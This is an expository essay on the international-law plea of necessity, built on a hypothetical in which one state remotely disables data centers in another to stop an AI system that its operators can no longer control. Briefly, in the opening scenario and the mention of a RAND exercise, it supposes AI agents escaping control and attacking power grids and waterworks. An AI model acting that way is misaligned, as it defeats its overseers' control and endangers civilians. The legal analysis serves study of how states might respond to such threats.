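# Weighing essential interests when a state disables data centers in another state to stop a dangerous AI system

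## The necessity plea and the two interests it compares

Necessity is a plea in the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for breaking an international obligation. A state that pleads necessity accepts that its act did not conform to the obligation, but argues that the act was not wrongful because it was the only way to save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The standard wording is in Article 25 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts statements of general international law. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that the conditions it took from the draft of Article 25 "reflect customary international law", which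 binds states without a treaty.

Older disputes over the plea concerned matters such as an unpaid Ottoman debt and the hunting of fur seals on the high seas. Data centers raise a harder case. Suppose a company in State H runs an AI system that neither the company nor the system's developer can direct or stop any longer. From servers in H, the system breaks into power grids and waterworks abroad. H's government cannot or will not shut it down. State A, one of the countries under attack, sends commands over the internet that cut the servers off. The intrusions end, but a group of hospitals in H loses access to patient records because it had rented machines in the same buildings.

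*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organization. The players formed a simulated National Security Council committee and recommended a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise is not evidence that such an attack is near, but it illustrates a decision that a government might face. In the case of A and H, A, the acting state, has interfered with equipment on the territory of H, the host state, and must justify this legally.

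### What A switches off

A data center is a building full of computers, called servers, and the power supply, cooling and network cables that keep them running. Many organizations that run software there own none of the machines and rent computing time and storage from a cloud provider, which spreads its customers across its servers. The provider groups neighbouring data centers into a cloud region and sells the region as one location. A region usually has several sites on separate power, so that a fire at one leaves the others working. Failover means switching a service to a standby copy on other machines when its usual machines stop.

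An AI developer and a hospital can use the same data center without knowing of each other. The developer's specialized chips tend to sit in their own racks, but those racks may share power lines and network links with the hospital's, and sometimes the provider's log-in and storage systems. The hospital may also run its own AI. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes AI as already embedded in health care, finance and power grids, and warns against relying on computing infrastructure under foreign control.

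Much of the damage depends on A's method. If A can limit the operation to the racks or customer account that run the AI system, the hospital may notice nothing. If A cuts the site's network links or power, every tenant there loses service and depends on its own failover. A hospital with a current copy in another region may recover quickly, but one whose only backups are in the same building must wait until the building is back in service. Damage to a few sites can also disrupt service across a region. Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, drone debris damaged a third in Bahrain, and regional outages followed, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

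Failover can also keep the AI system running. If copies of it run in several regions, closing one region may leave the danger in place, and A will then struggle to claim that the closure safeguarded anything.

### The breach, and the pleas that may not fit

A owes H respect for its territorial sovereignty. States disagree on whether a remote shutdown breaches that duty, and Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts their positions into three camps. France and the African Union treat any unauthorized access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as a breach, whatever its effects. Most Western states look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, which is also the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an international expert group's statement of the law on cyber operations. The United Kingdom does not accept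 that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position.

Servers that no longer run have lost their functionality in any ordinary sense of the word, so France, the African Union and most Western states would consider A in breach of international law. Under the British view, A might not need to plead necessity unless the shutdown amounts to a coercive intervention in H's affairs.

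The Commission's articles list six circumstances that can remove the wrongfulness of a breach. Consent is the simplest. If H's government lacks the means to act and asks A for help, A's action does not wrong H. But H must actually express its consent, and do so freely. A cannot presume consent just because H would have agreed if asked. The cloud provider's permission is not enough, since Article 20 covers only the consent of states. In the case above, H has either said nothing or refused, so A cannot rely on consent.

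A countermeasure is a breach that an injured state commits in answer to an earlier breach by another state, to make that state stop and repair the harm. A would first have to show that H committed such a breach, and a private company's runaway AI system is not by itself an act of H. If H could have stopped the system and refused, A can argue that H failed in its duty of due diligence, the duty to prevent harmful operations from its territory, but A then bears the risk of being mistaken about H's capacity or about the duty. Countermeasures also fit A's purpose poorly, because the Commission allows them only to induce the other state to comply, and A wants to stop the AI system itself.

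*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which Norwegian technicians find malware driving up the pressure in a gas pipeline, which will probably burst within hours. They trace the traffic to a server near Moscow but can learn nothing about its owner. Norway could destroy the server under a plea of necessity without proving that Russia was behind the malware, or even that Russia had been careless. Germany similarly holds that a state may invoke necessity before it has established where a cyber measure came from, in a statement reproduced in *Plea of necessity* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

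Self-defence requires an armed attack. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups on the territory of a state that is unable or unwilling to deal with them, but that doctrine remains contested, and nobody has settled how it would apply to software that no person directs. Distress covers officials who act to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care, such as a captain who takes a damaged ship into a foreign port. The International Law Commission excluded general emergencies from distress. Force majeure covers conduct over which the state had no real choice, so it does not apply to state A, which chose to disable the data centers.

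Necessity, by contrast, does not require that H consented, acted wrongfully or launched an attack. That explains both why the plea attracts A and why the Commission is suspicious of it. In its commentary, the Commission warns that necessity "will only rarely be available" and cites Germany's attempt to justify its occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 as the classic example of abuse.

### The two sides of Article 25

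Under the Commission's Article 25, a state may not invoke necessity unless its act passes two tests in paragraph 1. Paragraph 1(a) covers the interest that A is trying to protect. That interest must be essential, the peril to it must be "grave and imminent", and the shutdown must be "the only way" to protect it. Paragraph 1(b) covers the interests that A harms. The shutdown must "not seriously impair an essential interest" of the state or states to which A owes the obligation, or of "the international community as a whole". That last phrase is missing from the conditions that the ICJ took from the earlier draft.

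The term "essential interest" applies to both states' interests. According to the Commission, whether an interest is essential depends on all the circumstances. The interest A protects may belong to the state, its people or the international community. A can point to the lives that would be lost in an AI catastrophe, meaning mass loss of life or the collapse of basic state functions, while H can point to its hospitals, its banks and the running of its government.

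However, A has to prove a danger, while H only has to show what happened. The Commission requires a peril that is "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", though it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. If the shutdown works, a court will see several days of hospital records showing cancelled operations, but no catastrophe. Lahmann criticizes courts and tribunals for hindsight bias when they decide, years later, that a state had other options. The same bias could distort this comparison, always to A's disadvantage.

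Paragraph 1(b) also leaves some doubt about whose losses count. Suppose a third country, T, keeps its tax records in H's cloud region. The text protects states "towards which the obligation exists". If the only duty A broke was its duty to respect H's territory, T is not one of those states, and its loss could count only as part of a harm to the international community. The commentary refers more loosely to "the other State or States concerned", which would include T. When a cloud region serves several countries, this difference could decide the case.

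The text and commentary differ more on the comparison itself. Paragraph 1(b), read alone, limits the harm A may do, with no exception for a very great benefit. Yet the Commission writes in its commentary that the interest A relies on "must outweigh all other considerations" on a reasonable assessment, which implies weighing. A court would therefore have to choose between two readings. On the bar reading, any serious impairment of an essential interest defeats the plea, whatever A saved. On the balancing reading, A succeeds if the interest it saved clearly outweighs the one it harmed.

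Three further conditions apply, whichever reading is right. "Only way" means that A's plea fails if any other lawful means could have protected its interest, even if that means was costlier, less convenient, or required cooperation with other states or through an international organization. Under paragraph 2(b), A loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency, which would be in question if A's own government had commissioned the AI system. Under paragraph 2(a), the plea is unavailable where the obligation excludes it, explicitly or by implication. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Necessity (as a defence)* treats the humanitarian law of armed conflict as excluding the plea except where a rule expressly allows it.

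A must meet all of these conditions. It is not the sole judge of whether it has done so, and it bears the burden of proof because it is seeking to excuse its own conduct. Even if the plea succeeds, the duty to respect H's sovereignty revives as soon as the peril ends, so A would then have to let the servers come back online. Article 27 also leaves open whether A must compensate H for material loss. Hungary, which pleaded necessity in the 1997 case for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, conceded that it would owe its treaty partner compensation even if the plea succeeded.

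### The limit on force

None of this helps A if it bombs the data centers. Under Article 26, a state cannot rely on any of the six circumstances to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart even by agreement. The Commission counts the prohibition of aggression among those norms. Not every unlawful use of force is plainly an act of aggression, so Article 26 alone might leave a gap for a small strike. Paragraph 21 of the commentary to Article 25 largely closes this gap by explaining that the plea does not cover conduct already regulated by other rules of international law, specifically including those on the use of force. To justify a missile strike, A would need to rely on self-defence, authorization from the UN Security Council or H's consent.

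In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned vessel that was carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. Lawyers often cite the incident as a precedent on self-defence, but the Commission regards it as a case of necessity, from a time when the law on force "had a quite different basis". The facts closely resemble those of A and H. In both cases a private asset on foreign soil endangers a neighbour, and the government there has not dealt with it. Britain could not rely on necessity for such a raid today, because the law on force is now stricter.

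States have not agreed on when a cyber operation, such as a shutdown by remote command, counts as a use of force. A UN working group that negotiated for five years removed a proposed sentence on the question after objections, according to an opinion piece in The National (2026). Commentators generally accept that cyber activities which proximately result in death, injury or significant destruction are a use of force, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, puts the vast majority of cyber operations below the threshold, including many that disrupt a system or deny its use.

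Cutting servers off from the network without damaging them would not normally be a use of force, and the weighing in Article 25 matters for measures of this kind. But if hospital patients die because doctors cannot open their records, and a court treats the deaths as the proximate result of the shutdown, then A has used force and the necessity plea fails before any weighing of interests. A therefore has a legal reason, as well as a humane one, to keep the hospital's servers running even where closing the whole site would be quicker.

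## What the drafting record says about essential interests

The International Law Commission built Article 25 around essential interests but did not define them in the text. Roberto Ago prepared the first version as special rapporteur, the member who writes the reports on a topic and proposes the articles. The Commission provisionally adopted it in 1980 as draft Article 33. James Crawford, a later special rapporteur, reopened the draft in 1999, and the Commission changed whose interests count before finishing the articles in 2001.

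### From two states to the whole community

In 1980 the Commission treated necessity as a matter between two states. A state could act only to save an essential interest of its own, and it had to spare only the essential interests of the state to which it owed the obligation. The ICJ kept both limits when it listed the conditions for necessity in 1997. It required an essential interest of "the State which is the author of the act" and mentioned harm only to the state towards which the obligation existed.

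Under that wording, a court hearing the dispute between A and H would consider only what A stood to lose and what H lost. The loss to T, the third country with its tax records in H's cloud region, would not count against A's plea. A state that was not threatened itself also could not plead necessity on behalf of the countries under attack. If another state, B, had engineers who could shut off the servers, but the AI system had not attacked B's own networks, B would have no essential interest of its own to protect, and its plea would fail at the first condition.

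The Commission rewrote both halves of the test. Paragraph 1(a) now covers "an essential interest" without specifying whose, which leaves room for B. Paragraph 1(b) now protects the essential interests of every state to which the acting state owes the obligation, and of the international community as a whole.

Crawford explained the change to paragraph 1(b) when he presented his second report on 15 June 1999. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), he calls it a minor alteration for cases where "the balance of interests was not merely bilateral". He meant obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole, so that a breach concerns every state. His example was the cases that Ethiopia and Liberia brought before the ICJ over South Africa's rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa implicitly argued that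 good governance there required apartheid. The policy affected the people of South West Africa, whose interests the 1980 test did not consider, rather than the individual interests of Ethiopia or Liberia.

Crawford wanted more victims to count against the acting state, which made the plea harder to win and lends no support to the idea that a state may break its obligations for everyone's benefit. That idea entered five weeks after he spoke, when the Drafting Committee presented a new text that dropped the words "of the State" from paragraph 1(a) as well. The text is printed in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999). The 2001 commentary shows that the Commission meant the omission, since its paragraph 2 describes necessity as a grave danger to the essential interests "of the State or of the international community as a whole".

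Both halves of the test refer to interests, a broader term than rights, and this helps both states. A has to show only that something vital to it is in danger, not that anyone violated its rights. H can rely on its hospitals' need for working servers even if no treaty entitles them to those servers.

### What makes an interest essential

Before the Commission took up the subject, governments and tribunals tended to describe necessity in terms of survival. In 1832 Portugal took property from British subjects, contrary to a treaty, to feed troops putting down unrest. The British government's legal advice was that the treaty could give way to measures indispensable to "the safety, and even to the very existence of the State". In 1912 the tribunal in the dispute over the Ottoman debt asked whether paying would have been "self-destructive", and found that it would not. Nineteenth-century governments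 also tied necessity to supposed fundamental rights of states, and the abuses that followed turned many writers against the plea.

The International Law Commission did not carry the survival test into Article 25, so a state does not have to show a threat to its existence, though such a threat is enough. The commentary mentions three interests that states have invoked necessity to protect: the environment, the existence of the state and its people in a public emergency, and the safety of a civilian population.

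The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* illustrates the lower threshold. In March 1967 this Liberian tanker ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn off the remaining oil. The oil clearly did not endanger the existence of the United Kingdom. No state protested, and governments later concluded a convention on intervention in such cases. The British government never offered a legal justification, so the Commission itself classed the bombing as an instance of necessity.

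The commentary's list should be read with some care because it records what states have said they were protecting, and in several of the episodes no court ruled on the claim. The Commission wrote only that tribunals had accepted the plea in principle, "or at least not rejected" it. In his 2012 article *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, Robert Sloane calls this "hardly a robust affirmation" that the plea belongs to customary law.

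Even so, A should have little trouble showing that the interest it invokes is of an essential kind. An AI system that breaks into power grids and waterworks endangers the safety of a civilian population, and an AI catastrophe would also threaten the existence of the state and its people. H can rely on the same words about civilian safety for its hospitals. A tax office or a bank's payment system is harder to place, because the Commission gave examples only of interests that states tried to save, not of interests whose impairment defeated a plea. H would have to argue from the circumstances, such as how many people depend on the service and whether anything can replace it while the servers are down. The same service could be essential to a country that runs all its hospitals from servers in one region, but not if the country has a working copy elsewhere.

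The obligation A would breach also counts in the weighing. In paragraph 1 of the commentary, the Commission describes necessity as a reason not to perform an obligation "of lesser weight or urgency". Crawford had said in 1999 that an excuse does not cancel the obligation, so the obligation keeps some weight when a court decides whether the excuse applies. H's territorial sovereignty would therefore count for something even if A's shutdown harmed no hospital. Whether A's gains can outweigh a serious harm to H is a separate dispute, over paragraph 17 of the commentary.

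### How certain the danger must be

Crawford also considered how much scientific uncertainty the article should tolerate. One option was to include the precautionary principle, which would have helped states to act against a serious threat before scientists agreed that it was real. After "some vacillation" he decided against it, because the ICJ had endorsed the existing text and necessity stood, in his words, at "the outer edge of the tolerance of international law for wrongful conduct". But he did not want to require a state to prove beyond doubt that the threatened harm would occur.

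In paragraph 16 of the commentary, the Commission accepted that informed experts may disagree on whether a peril exists, how grave or imminent it is, and whether the proposed response is the only one, as they do about endangered species or the safety of a large dam. Such disagreement does not by itself defeat the plea. State A could therefore succeed even if some AI researchers thought the system harmless, but it would have to show more than that other researchers were worried.

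Crawford would have excused a ship's captain who acted in distress, reasonably believing that lives were at risk, even if the alarm turned out to be false. But the test for necessity is objective, so the reasonable belief of A's officials is not enough by itself.

### What "the international community as a whole" means

The ICJ had used the phrase "international community as a whole" in 1970, in the *Barcelona Traction* case, when describing obligations so important that all states have a legal interest in their protection. Its examples included the bans on aggression and genocide and the protection of people from slavery and racial discrimination. The Commission also pointed to the preambles of treaties on hostage-taking, terrorist bombings and the International Criminal Court.

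Article 25 refers to the "international community as a whole", while the article on peremptory norms in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refers to the "international community of States as a whole". The Commission explained that the words "of States" stress the primacy of states in making international law, especially peremptory norms. Article 25 does not concern lawmaking, and the shorter phrase was sufficient. The Commission presented the difference as a point of terminology, so a cloud company could hardly use it to argue that it belongs to the community and that its business losses count.

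The international community is not an organization and has no office that could authorize B to act. The number of affected states does not establish a community interest. If T and five of its neighbours lose their tax records, each suffers its own loss, but that loss does not resemble the matters that the ICJ listed. In *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, his 2002 edition of the text and commentaries, Crawford presents human rights and the environment as the typical general public interests that the articles accommodate. Mass loss of life in many countries fits that description much better than a regional outage.

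The community's interests count on both sides of the test. If people across the world depended for their safety on a service run from H's data centers, H could argue that the shutdown seriously impaired an interest of the community, even if A or B claimed to be acting for that community.

### Acting for everyone without a mandate

Under Article 25 of the 2001 text, B may plead an interest of the international community even if B has not been injured and has no mandate. In its commentary to Article 1, the Commission states that every state, as a member of that community, has a legal interest in protecting certain basic rights. That interest does not by itself entitle a state to enter another's territory, and B would still have to meet every condition of Article 25.

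The Commission's clearest precedent is a Russian decree of 1893 that prohibited sealing in part of the high seas. No state had jurisdiction there and no international rules applied, and Russia feared that hunters would wipe out the fur seals. In February 1893 its foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador that the approaching hunting season had created an "absolute necessity" for provisional measures. He stressed that they were precautionary and offered to negotiate a longer-term settlement with Britain. The Commission identified the essential interest as the natural environment of an area outside every state's jurisdiction.

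The decree is good authority that an essential interest need not lie on the acting state's own territory, but weaker authority for a state with no stake of its own. In his 1999 speech, Crawford placed the seals "off the Russian coast", which suggests that Russia had more reason to care about them than a distant country would. The footnote to his remark cites a different fur seal dispute, the arbitration between the United States and Britain. He also said that a state pleading necessity acts in its own interests "or in other interests of concern to it". Russia easily fits that description. B would too if the AI system could spread to its networks next, but perhaps not if B only disapproved of events abroad.

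The seals case is a poor guide to data centers except on the type of interest. Russia made rules for ships in an area that no state governed. B would interfere with equipment in H, which has its own police and courts and may have the legal power to close the site itself, so B would have to explain why it could not get H to act. The harm also differs, since Russia's decree kept foreign hunters from taking seals, whereas a shutdown could deprive patients of treatment.

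A century later Canada relied on a similar concern, although an international body, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, had already adopted measures to conserve fish stocks that straddle the edge of coastal waters. Canada considered these measures ineffective. It passed a law in 1994 declaring that the stocks of the Grand Banks were "threatened with extinction", and its officials then boarded and seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Spain replied that concern for conservation could not justify the arrest, because the arrest violated the convention that set up the organization. The ICJ found that it had no jurisdiction. In a settlement with the European Community, Canada agreed to release the ship and to stop applying its regulations to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, while both sides maintained their legal positions.

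The Commission did not decide whether Canada was justified in the *Estai* case, but its commentary on the "only way" requirement weakens Canada's position, because it gives conservation through the competent regional fisheries agency as an example of a cooperative alternative. Canada could answer that it had tried the agency and the agency had failed. B would need a similar answer about H, and about any international body able to deal with the AI system in time.

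The drafters also discussed a case that is closer to a remote shutdown, because it involves entry into another state's territory. The British government had asked whether distress should cover police officers who cross a border to rescue someone from a mob when they have no particular responsibility for that person. Crawford replied that necessity ought to cover such a case. If he was right, a state may enter its neighbour's territory to save strangers, and B's position looks much stronger. But Crawford was giving his opinion as rapporteur in a debate, and the Commission did not repeat the example in its commentary to Article 25. The British position was also awkward, since the United Kingdom was the only government that wanted the article on necessity deleted.

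Crawford would not extend the idea to armed rescue. The 1980 commentary had suggested that necessity might excuse some humanitarian interventions, which he considered inconsistent with the draft's text. The 2001 commentary also keeps armed rescue outside Article 25, so B can plead necessity to protect the lives of strangers if it cuts a network connection, but not if it fires a missile.

### The case against a guardian of the community

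H could also attack the legal standing of the wider text. The conditions that the ICJ declared customary in 1997 required an interest of the acting state, and the Commission widened the rule afterwards. Sloane points out that the ICJ cited no authority but the Commission's own draft and did not examine what states do or what they believe the law requires. The Commission then cited the ICJ in support of the final article, and in 2004 the ICJ treated Article 25 as custom, again without analysis. If this reasoning is as weak as Sloane believes, the right to plead a community interest has the least support, because the ICJ did not mention it in 1997.

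Sloane is also uneasy about any general defence of choosing the lesser evil. National legislatures and courts limit such a defence, and he doubts that international law has reliable equivalents. The worry is greater when a state claims to act for humanity, because it could in principle concern itself with any data center in the world, while a state protecting its own power grid has to show a threat to that grid.

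Yet Sloane does not want necessity to serve only the state that pleads it. He proposes that tribunals openly compare the competing interests, guided by human dignity and welfare, "perhaps through states, but not for states". On that approach, it would matter little whether the people at risk from the AI system lived in A or B. The patients in H would count equally, as people who need treatment rather than as part of H's interests.

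In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Necessity in International Law* (2016), Ryan Manton defends the plea of necessity as a safety valve that keeps international law from breaking under the harsh results of demanding compliance at all costs. He considers fears of abuse unfounded because customary law constrains the defence. He describes necessity as the breach of an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". That description fits H if the AI system attacks only networks outside H. If the system threatens everyone, H is in as much danger as A, and the shutdown protects both populations. A could then argue that the shutdown served an essential interest of H, although H's government would reply that A had no authority to decide that for it.

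The dispute about community interests matters less to A than to B, because A is under attack and can rely on an essential interest of its own, even under the 1980 wording. The lives at risk in other countries add weight to A's plea, but the plea does not depend on them. B needs the wider text unless it can show that the danger will reach its own people.

B could also have to pay compensation. At the sitting before the International Law Commission's *1618th meeting* (1980), a member proposed an extra paragraph to make clear that necessity does not remove the duty to make good the damage. Crawford argued in 1999 that a state pleading necessity should bear the financial consequences, at least as far as is equitable, because it acts for interests of concern to it. That reason is weaker when B has protected dozens of countries that paid nothing. The Commission left B and the affected states to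 agree on whether B owes compensation and how much.

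## What courts and tribunals have decided

Courts and tribunals have rejected most pleas of necessity, usually without comparing the interests of the two states. The fullest judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), about dams on the Danube.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of locks and dams to generate electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods. The main power plant was to be at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, with a second dam at Nagymaros in Hungary, upstream of Budapest. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned most of its share of the project. Its government feared that the Nagymaros dam would lower the riverbed and endanger Budapest's drinking water, and that the Gabčíkovo works would damage groundwater and wildlife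 on the flood plain.

Both sides accepted the 1980 draft of Article 25 as the test. Crawford was one of Hungary's lawyers, and Václav Mikulka, a serving member of the Commission, was one of Slovakia's. The parties' agreement may help explain why the ICJ called the conditions customary without examining what states do, an omission that Sloane criticizes.

The judges had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concerns for its environment related to an essential interest. They followed the Commission in not requiring a threat to Hungary's existence, and recalled their own earlier description of the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". At this stage they considered only what kind of interest Hungary claimed, and left the severity and certainty of the harm from the dams to the test of peril.

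Hungary failed that test. The judges held that even serious uncertainty about ecological effects could not by itself establish a peril. At Nagymaros, much of the danger depended on how the Gabčíkovo plant would operate, which the two governments had not yet settled. Much of the damage that Hungary feared there also predated the dam, because digging for building materials had deepened part of the riverbed before 1980. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast for Gabčíkovo would need at least five years of monitoring after the works were complete. The judges did not need to decide which side's scientists were right.

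Hungary also had other options, such as discharging gravel into the river to protect the bed, or treating the river water before supplying it to Budapest. The higher cost of treatment did not establish necessity. Negotiations that might have changed the project were still under way. Hungary had also helped to create its own difficulty by asking for slower work in 1983 and faster work in 1989, then stopping work three months after the second request. The judges concluded that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the peril.

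The ICJ therefore found "no need to consider" whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. Later in the judgment, the court noted that the two countries had made vast investments and that the works at Gabčíkovo were nearly finished. It also cited a fact-finding mission's report that leaving the system unused would cause considerable financial losses and could cause serious environmental problems. It did not say whether any of these losses affected an essential interest. The judgment gives H no guidance on whether losing its payment systems or tax records would impair an essential interest.

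The Commission's commentary on paragraph 1(b) cites paragraph 58 of the judgment as affirming that a court must take the other state's interest into account, although the judges declined to consider the question there. They did list the condition protecting that interest among the customary conditions in paragraph 52, but they did not explain in either paragraph how to apply it, so the judgment supports neither the bar reading nor the balancing reading.

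The ICJ did compare the two states' positions in judging Czechoslovakia's response. After Hungary refused to resume work, Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube on its own territory in October 1992 and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water to its power plant. Slovakia defended this as a countermeasure. The ICJ rejected the defence because taking sole control of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. Manton cites the rules on countermeasures and self-defence to argue that international law already requires difficult comparisons of this kind.

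### Revenue at sea and a barrier on land

In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing vessels off West Africa. Guinea was applying its customs laws in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose flag the ship flew, took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which decided *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* in 1999.

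Guinea pleaded that it needed to protect its tax revenue from fuel sales. The tribunal found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril to any essential interest, and added that, however essential the revenue might be, extending customs laws out to sea was not the only way to protect it. The tribunal did not decide whether revenue can be an essential interest, and it did not address the harm to Saint Vincent. H would face the same doubt about whether its interest was essential if it complained only that the shutdown had delayed its tax collection.

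In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, the ICJ acknowledged that Israel faced deadly violence against its civilians and had a right, and even a duty, to protect them. But it was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only way to do so. It rejected necessity on that ground alone and did not discuss paragraph 1(b), although it had already found that the wall restricted Palestinians' movement and their access to work, health care and schools.

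The opinion is closer to A's case than the other decisions are, because Israel was protecting lives through a measure outside its own territory. The ICJ's finding concerned the route chosen for the wall, and A would likewise have to defend its choice of method. A court could accept that A had to stop the AI system and still reject the plea because A cut off the whole site when it could have isolated one customer's servers.

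### Argentina's crisis before the tribunals

Argentina has pleaded necessity more often than any other state in recent arbitration. *Investment tribunals the duty of compensation in cases of necessity* lists only Bolivia, Egypt and Zimbabwe as other states that have done so in published investment awards. Ukraine reportedly did so in an unpublished award.

Argentina's gas companies had tariffs tied to the dollar and US producer prices until January 2002, when an emergency law ended both links as the economy collapsed. US shareholders claimed compensation under the US-Argentina investment treaty before tribunals at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between investors and states. Argentina replied that it had acted out of necessity.

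In 2005, the tribunal that decided the gas company CMS's claim against Argentina accepted that the country's economic crisis was severe and that the need to prevent a major breakdown "might have entailed" an essential interest. It rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because economists had proposed other measures, such as adopting the dollar or subsidizing the people and industries affected, and because Argentina's own policies since the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis.

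On paragraph 1(b), the CMS tribunal saw no relevant harm to the international community. It called the treaty's protection of investors an important interest of the states that had signed it, but found it "difficult to say" whether that interest was essential. It concluded that Argentina had not seriously impaired an essential interest of the United States.

In 2006 another ICSID tribunal decided LG&E's claim over the same emergency law and accepted Argentina's plea of necessity. The tribunal described unemployment of almost 25 per cent, hospitals without basic supplies, riots in which tens of people died, and about a quarter of the population unable to afford enough food. It held that these conditions threatened Argentina's existence, its internal peace and "the possibility of maintaining its essential services in operation".

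H could also cite the last phrase. If a shutdown stopped hospitals and payments across H, H could argue that a tribunal had already treated the running of such services as an essential interest. If one group of hospitals lost its records for a few days, the harm would be much less severe than what Argentina faced, and H would need other arguments.

The LG&E tribunal also endorsed comparing the interests, citing the Commission for the view that the interest a state sacrifices must be less important than the one it preserves. But it applied paragraph 1(b) in a single sentence. It found no serious impairment of any other state's "rights" and did not identify any United States interest that it had weighed.

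The award also supports A less than its result suggests. The arbitrators wrote that their analysis of Article 25 did not by itself establish Argentina's defence. They relied mainly on Article XI of the investment treaty, which allows measures necessary for public order or essential security interests. A's duty to respect H's territory has no such clause.

The treaty clause is also why LG&E, rather than Argentina, had to bear the losses from the emergency, which the arbitrators dated from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. The CMS tribunal, by contrast, said in its ICSID award that a state that succeeds in a plea of necessity must still compensate the owner of the right it sacrificed. If A's plea succeeded, H could rely on that award and on Hungary's concession in 1997 to claim payment for its hospitals' losses.

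The Enron and Sempra tribunals rejected Argentina's plea of necessity in 2007. They accepted that the crisis was severe but were not persuaded that an essential interest was at stake, because they did not think the crisis had threatened the state's existence. This was close to the survival test that the International Law Commission had declined to adopt. The LG&E tribunal had found that the same crisis did threaten Argentina's existence, so a state cannot be sure that a court will accept even a national emergency as grave enough.

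### Whose harm counts

The Enron and Sempra tribunals agreed that Argentina had not seriously impaired an essential interest of the United States. But they also considered the investors, as the treaty's ultimate beneficiaries, and found that Argentina had seriously impaired the investors' essential interests. They appear to have treated this as another reason to reject the plea of necessity.

Manton objects that the arbitrators never compared the investors' interests with Argentina's. In his view, paragraph 1(b) exists because states are equal, and a company's interests do not have the same standing as a state's. The tribunal that decided Impregilo's claim against Argentina in 2011 expressly refused to count the investor's interests.

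A cloud provider in H would have an even weaker argument than Enron had, because an investment treaty contains promises about how a state will treat investors, while A's duty to respect H's territory is not a promise to companies. Patients do not need the Enron approach, because H can present their medical treatment as part of its own interest in the health of its people.

In 2015, a tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe under paragraph 1(b) in the von Pezold family's claim over land the government had taken. The arbitrators found unjustifiable racial discrimination. They reasoned that a state owes the international community as a whole a duty not to discriminate this way, so Zimbabwe had impaired an essential interest of that community. Their decision is an example of the bar reading because they did not ask whether Zimbabwe had protected something more important.

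Manton criticizes the tribunal for not explaining why the impairment was serious. He prefers the balancing reading, partly because Ago's original proposal excluded the plea only if the state sacrificed an interest "comparable or superior" to the one it was protecting. The award would be of limited use to H anyway, because A owes its duty to respect H's territory to H alone. H could not prove serious impairment merely by pointing to the kind of rule that A broke, and would need evidence of the shutdown's effects.

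Most tribunals have spent little time comparing the interests at stake, and Manton thinks this is because the answer was usually obvious. He relies on examples that Ago gave the Commission in 1980, including the *Torrey Canyon*, the fur seals and the Orinoco case, in which the risk of war between Venezuela and Colombia outweighed France's interest in one company's mineral and transport concession. Argentina's crisis fits the same pattern, with public health and order on one side and investors' money on the other.

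When Germany's Constitutional Court considered Argentina's unpaid debts, Judge Lübbe-Wolff wrote in dissent that state functions on which citizens' lives and health depend generally take precedence over creditors, provided that "no equally essential interests" were at stake on the creditors' side. A shutdown that affected hospitals in the host state, H, would not meet that condition, because those hospitals are an equally essential interest. The Argentine cases therefore offer little guidance on how a court should choose between patients in H and people in the acting state, A.

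Manton also suggests comparing the urgency of the two interests as well as their importance, which could help A. If a tsunami destroys one state's crops, that state may keep food it had promised to another because, although both have to feed their people, only the first faces a shortage now. Similarly, hospital records in H may be as important as clean water in A, but H's doctors might manage on paper for two days, while contaminated water would reach homes in A within hours. If H's intensive care units depended on the servers, the comparison of urgency could favour H.

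### Who judges the plea

In 1997 the ICJ adopted the International Law Commission's rule that a state is not the sole judge of its own plea of necessity. Argentina later argued that Article XI of its investment treaty with the United States left the decision to the state, so a tribunal could review only whether the state had acted in good faith.

The CMS tribunal rejected this argument. It accepted that a government in an emergency will act without first asking a court, but held that if another party later challenges the measures, the tribunal must decide for itself whether the conditions of necessity existed. The LG&E arbitrators also held that the clause did not leave the decision to Argentina, although they thought a good-faith review would not have differed much from the one they carried out.

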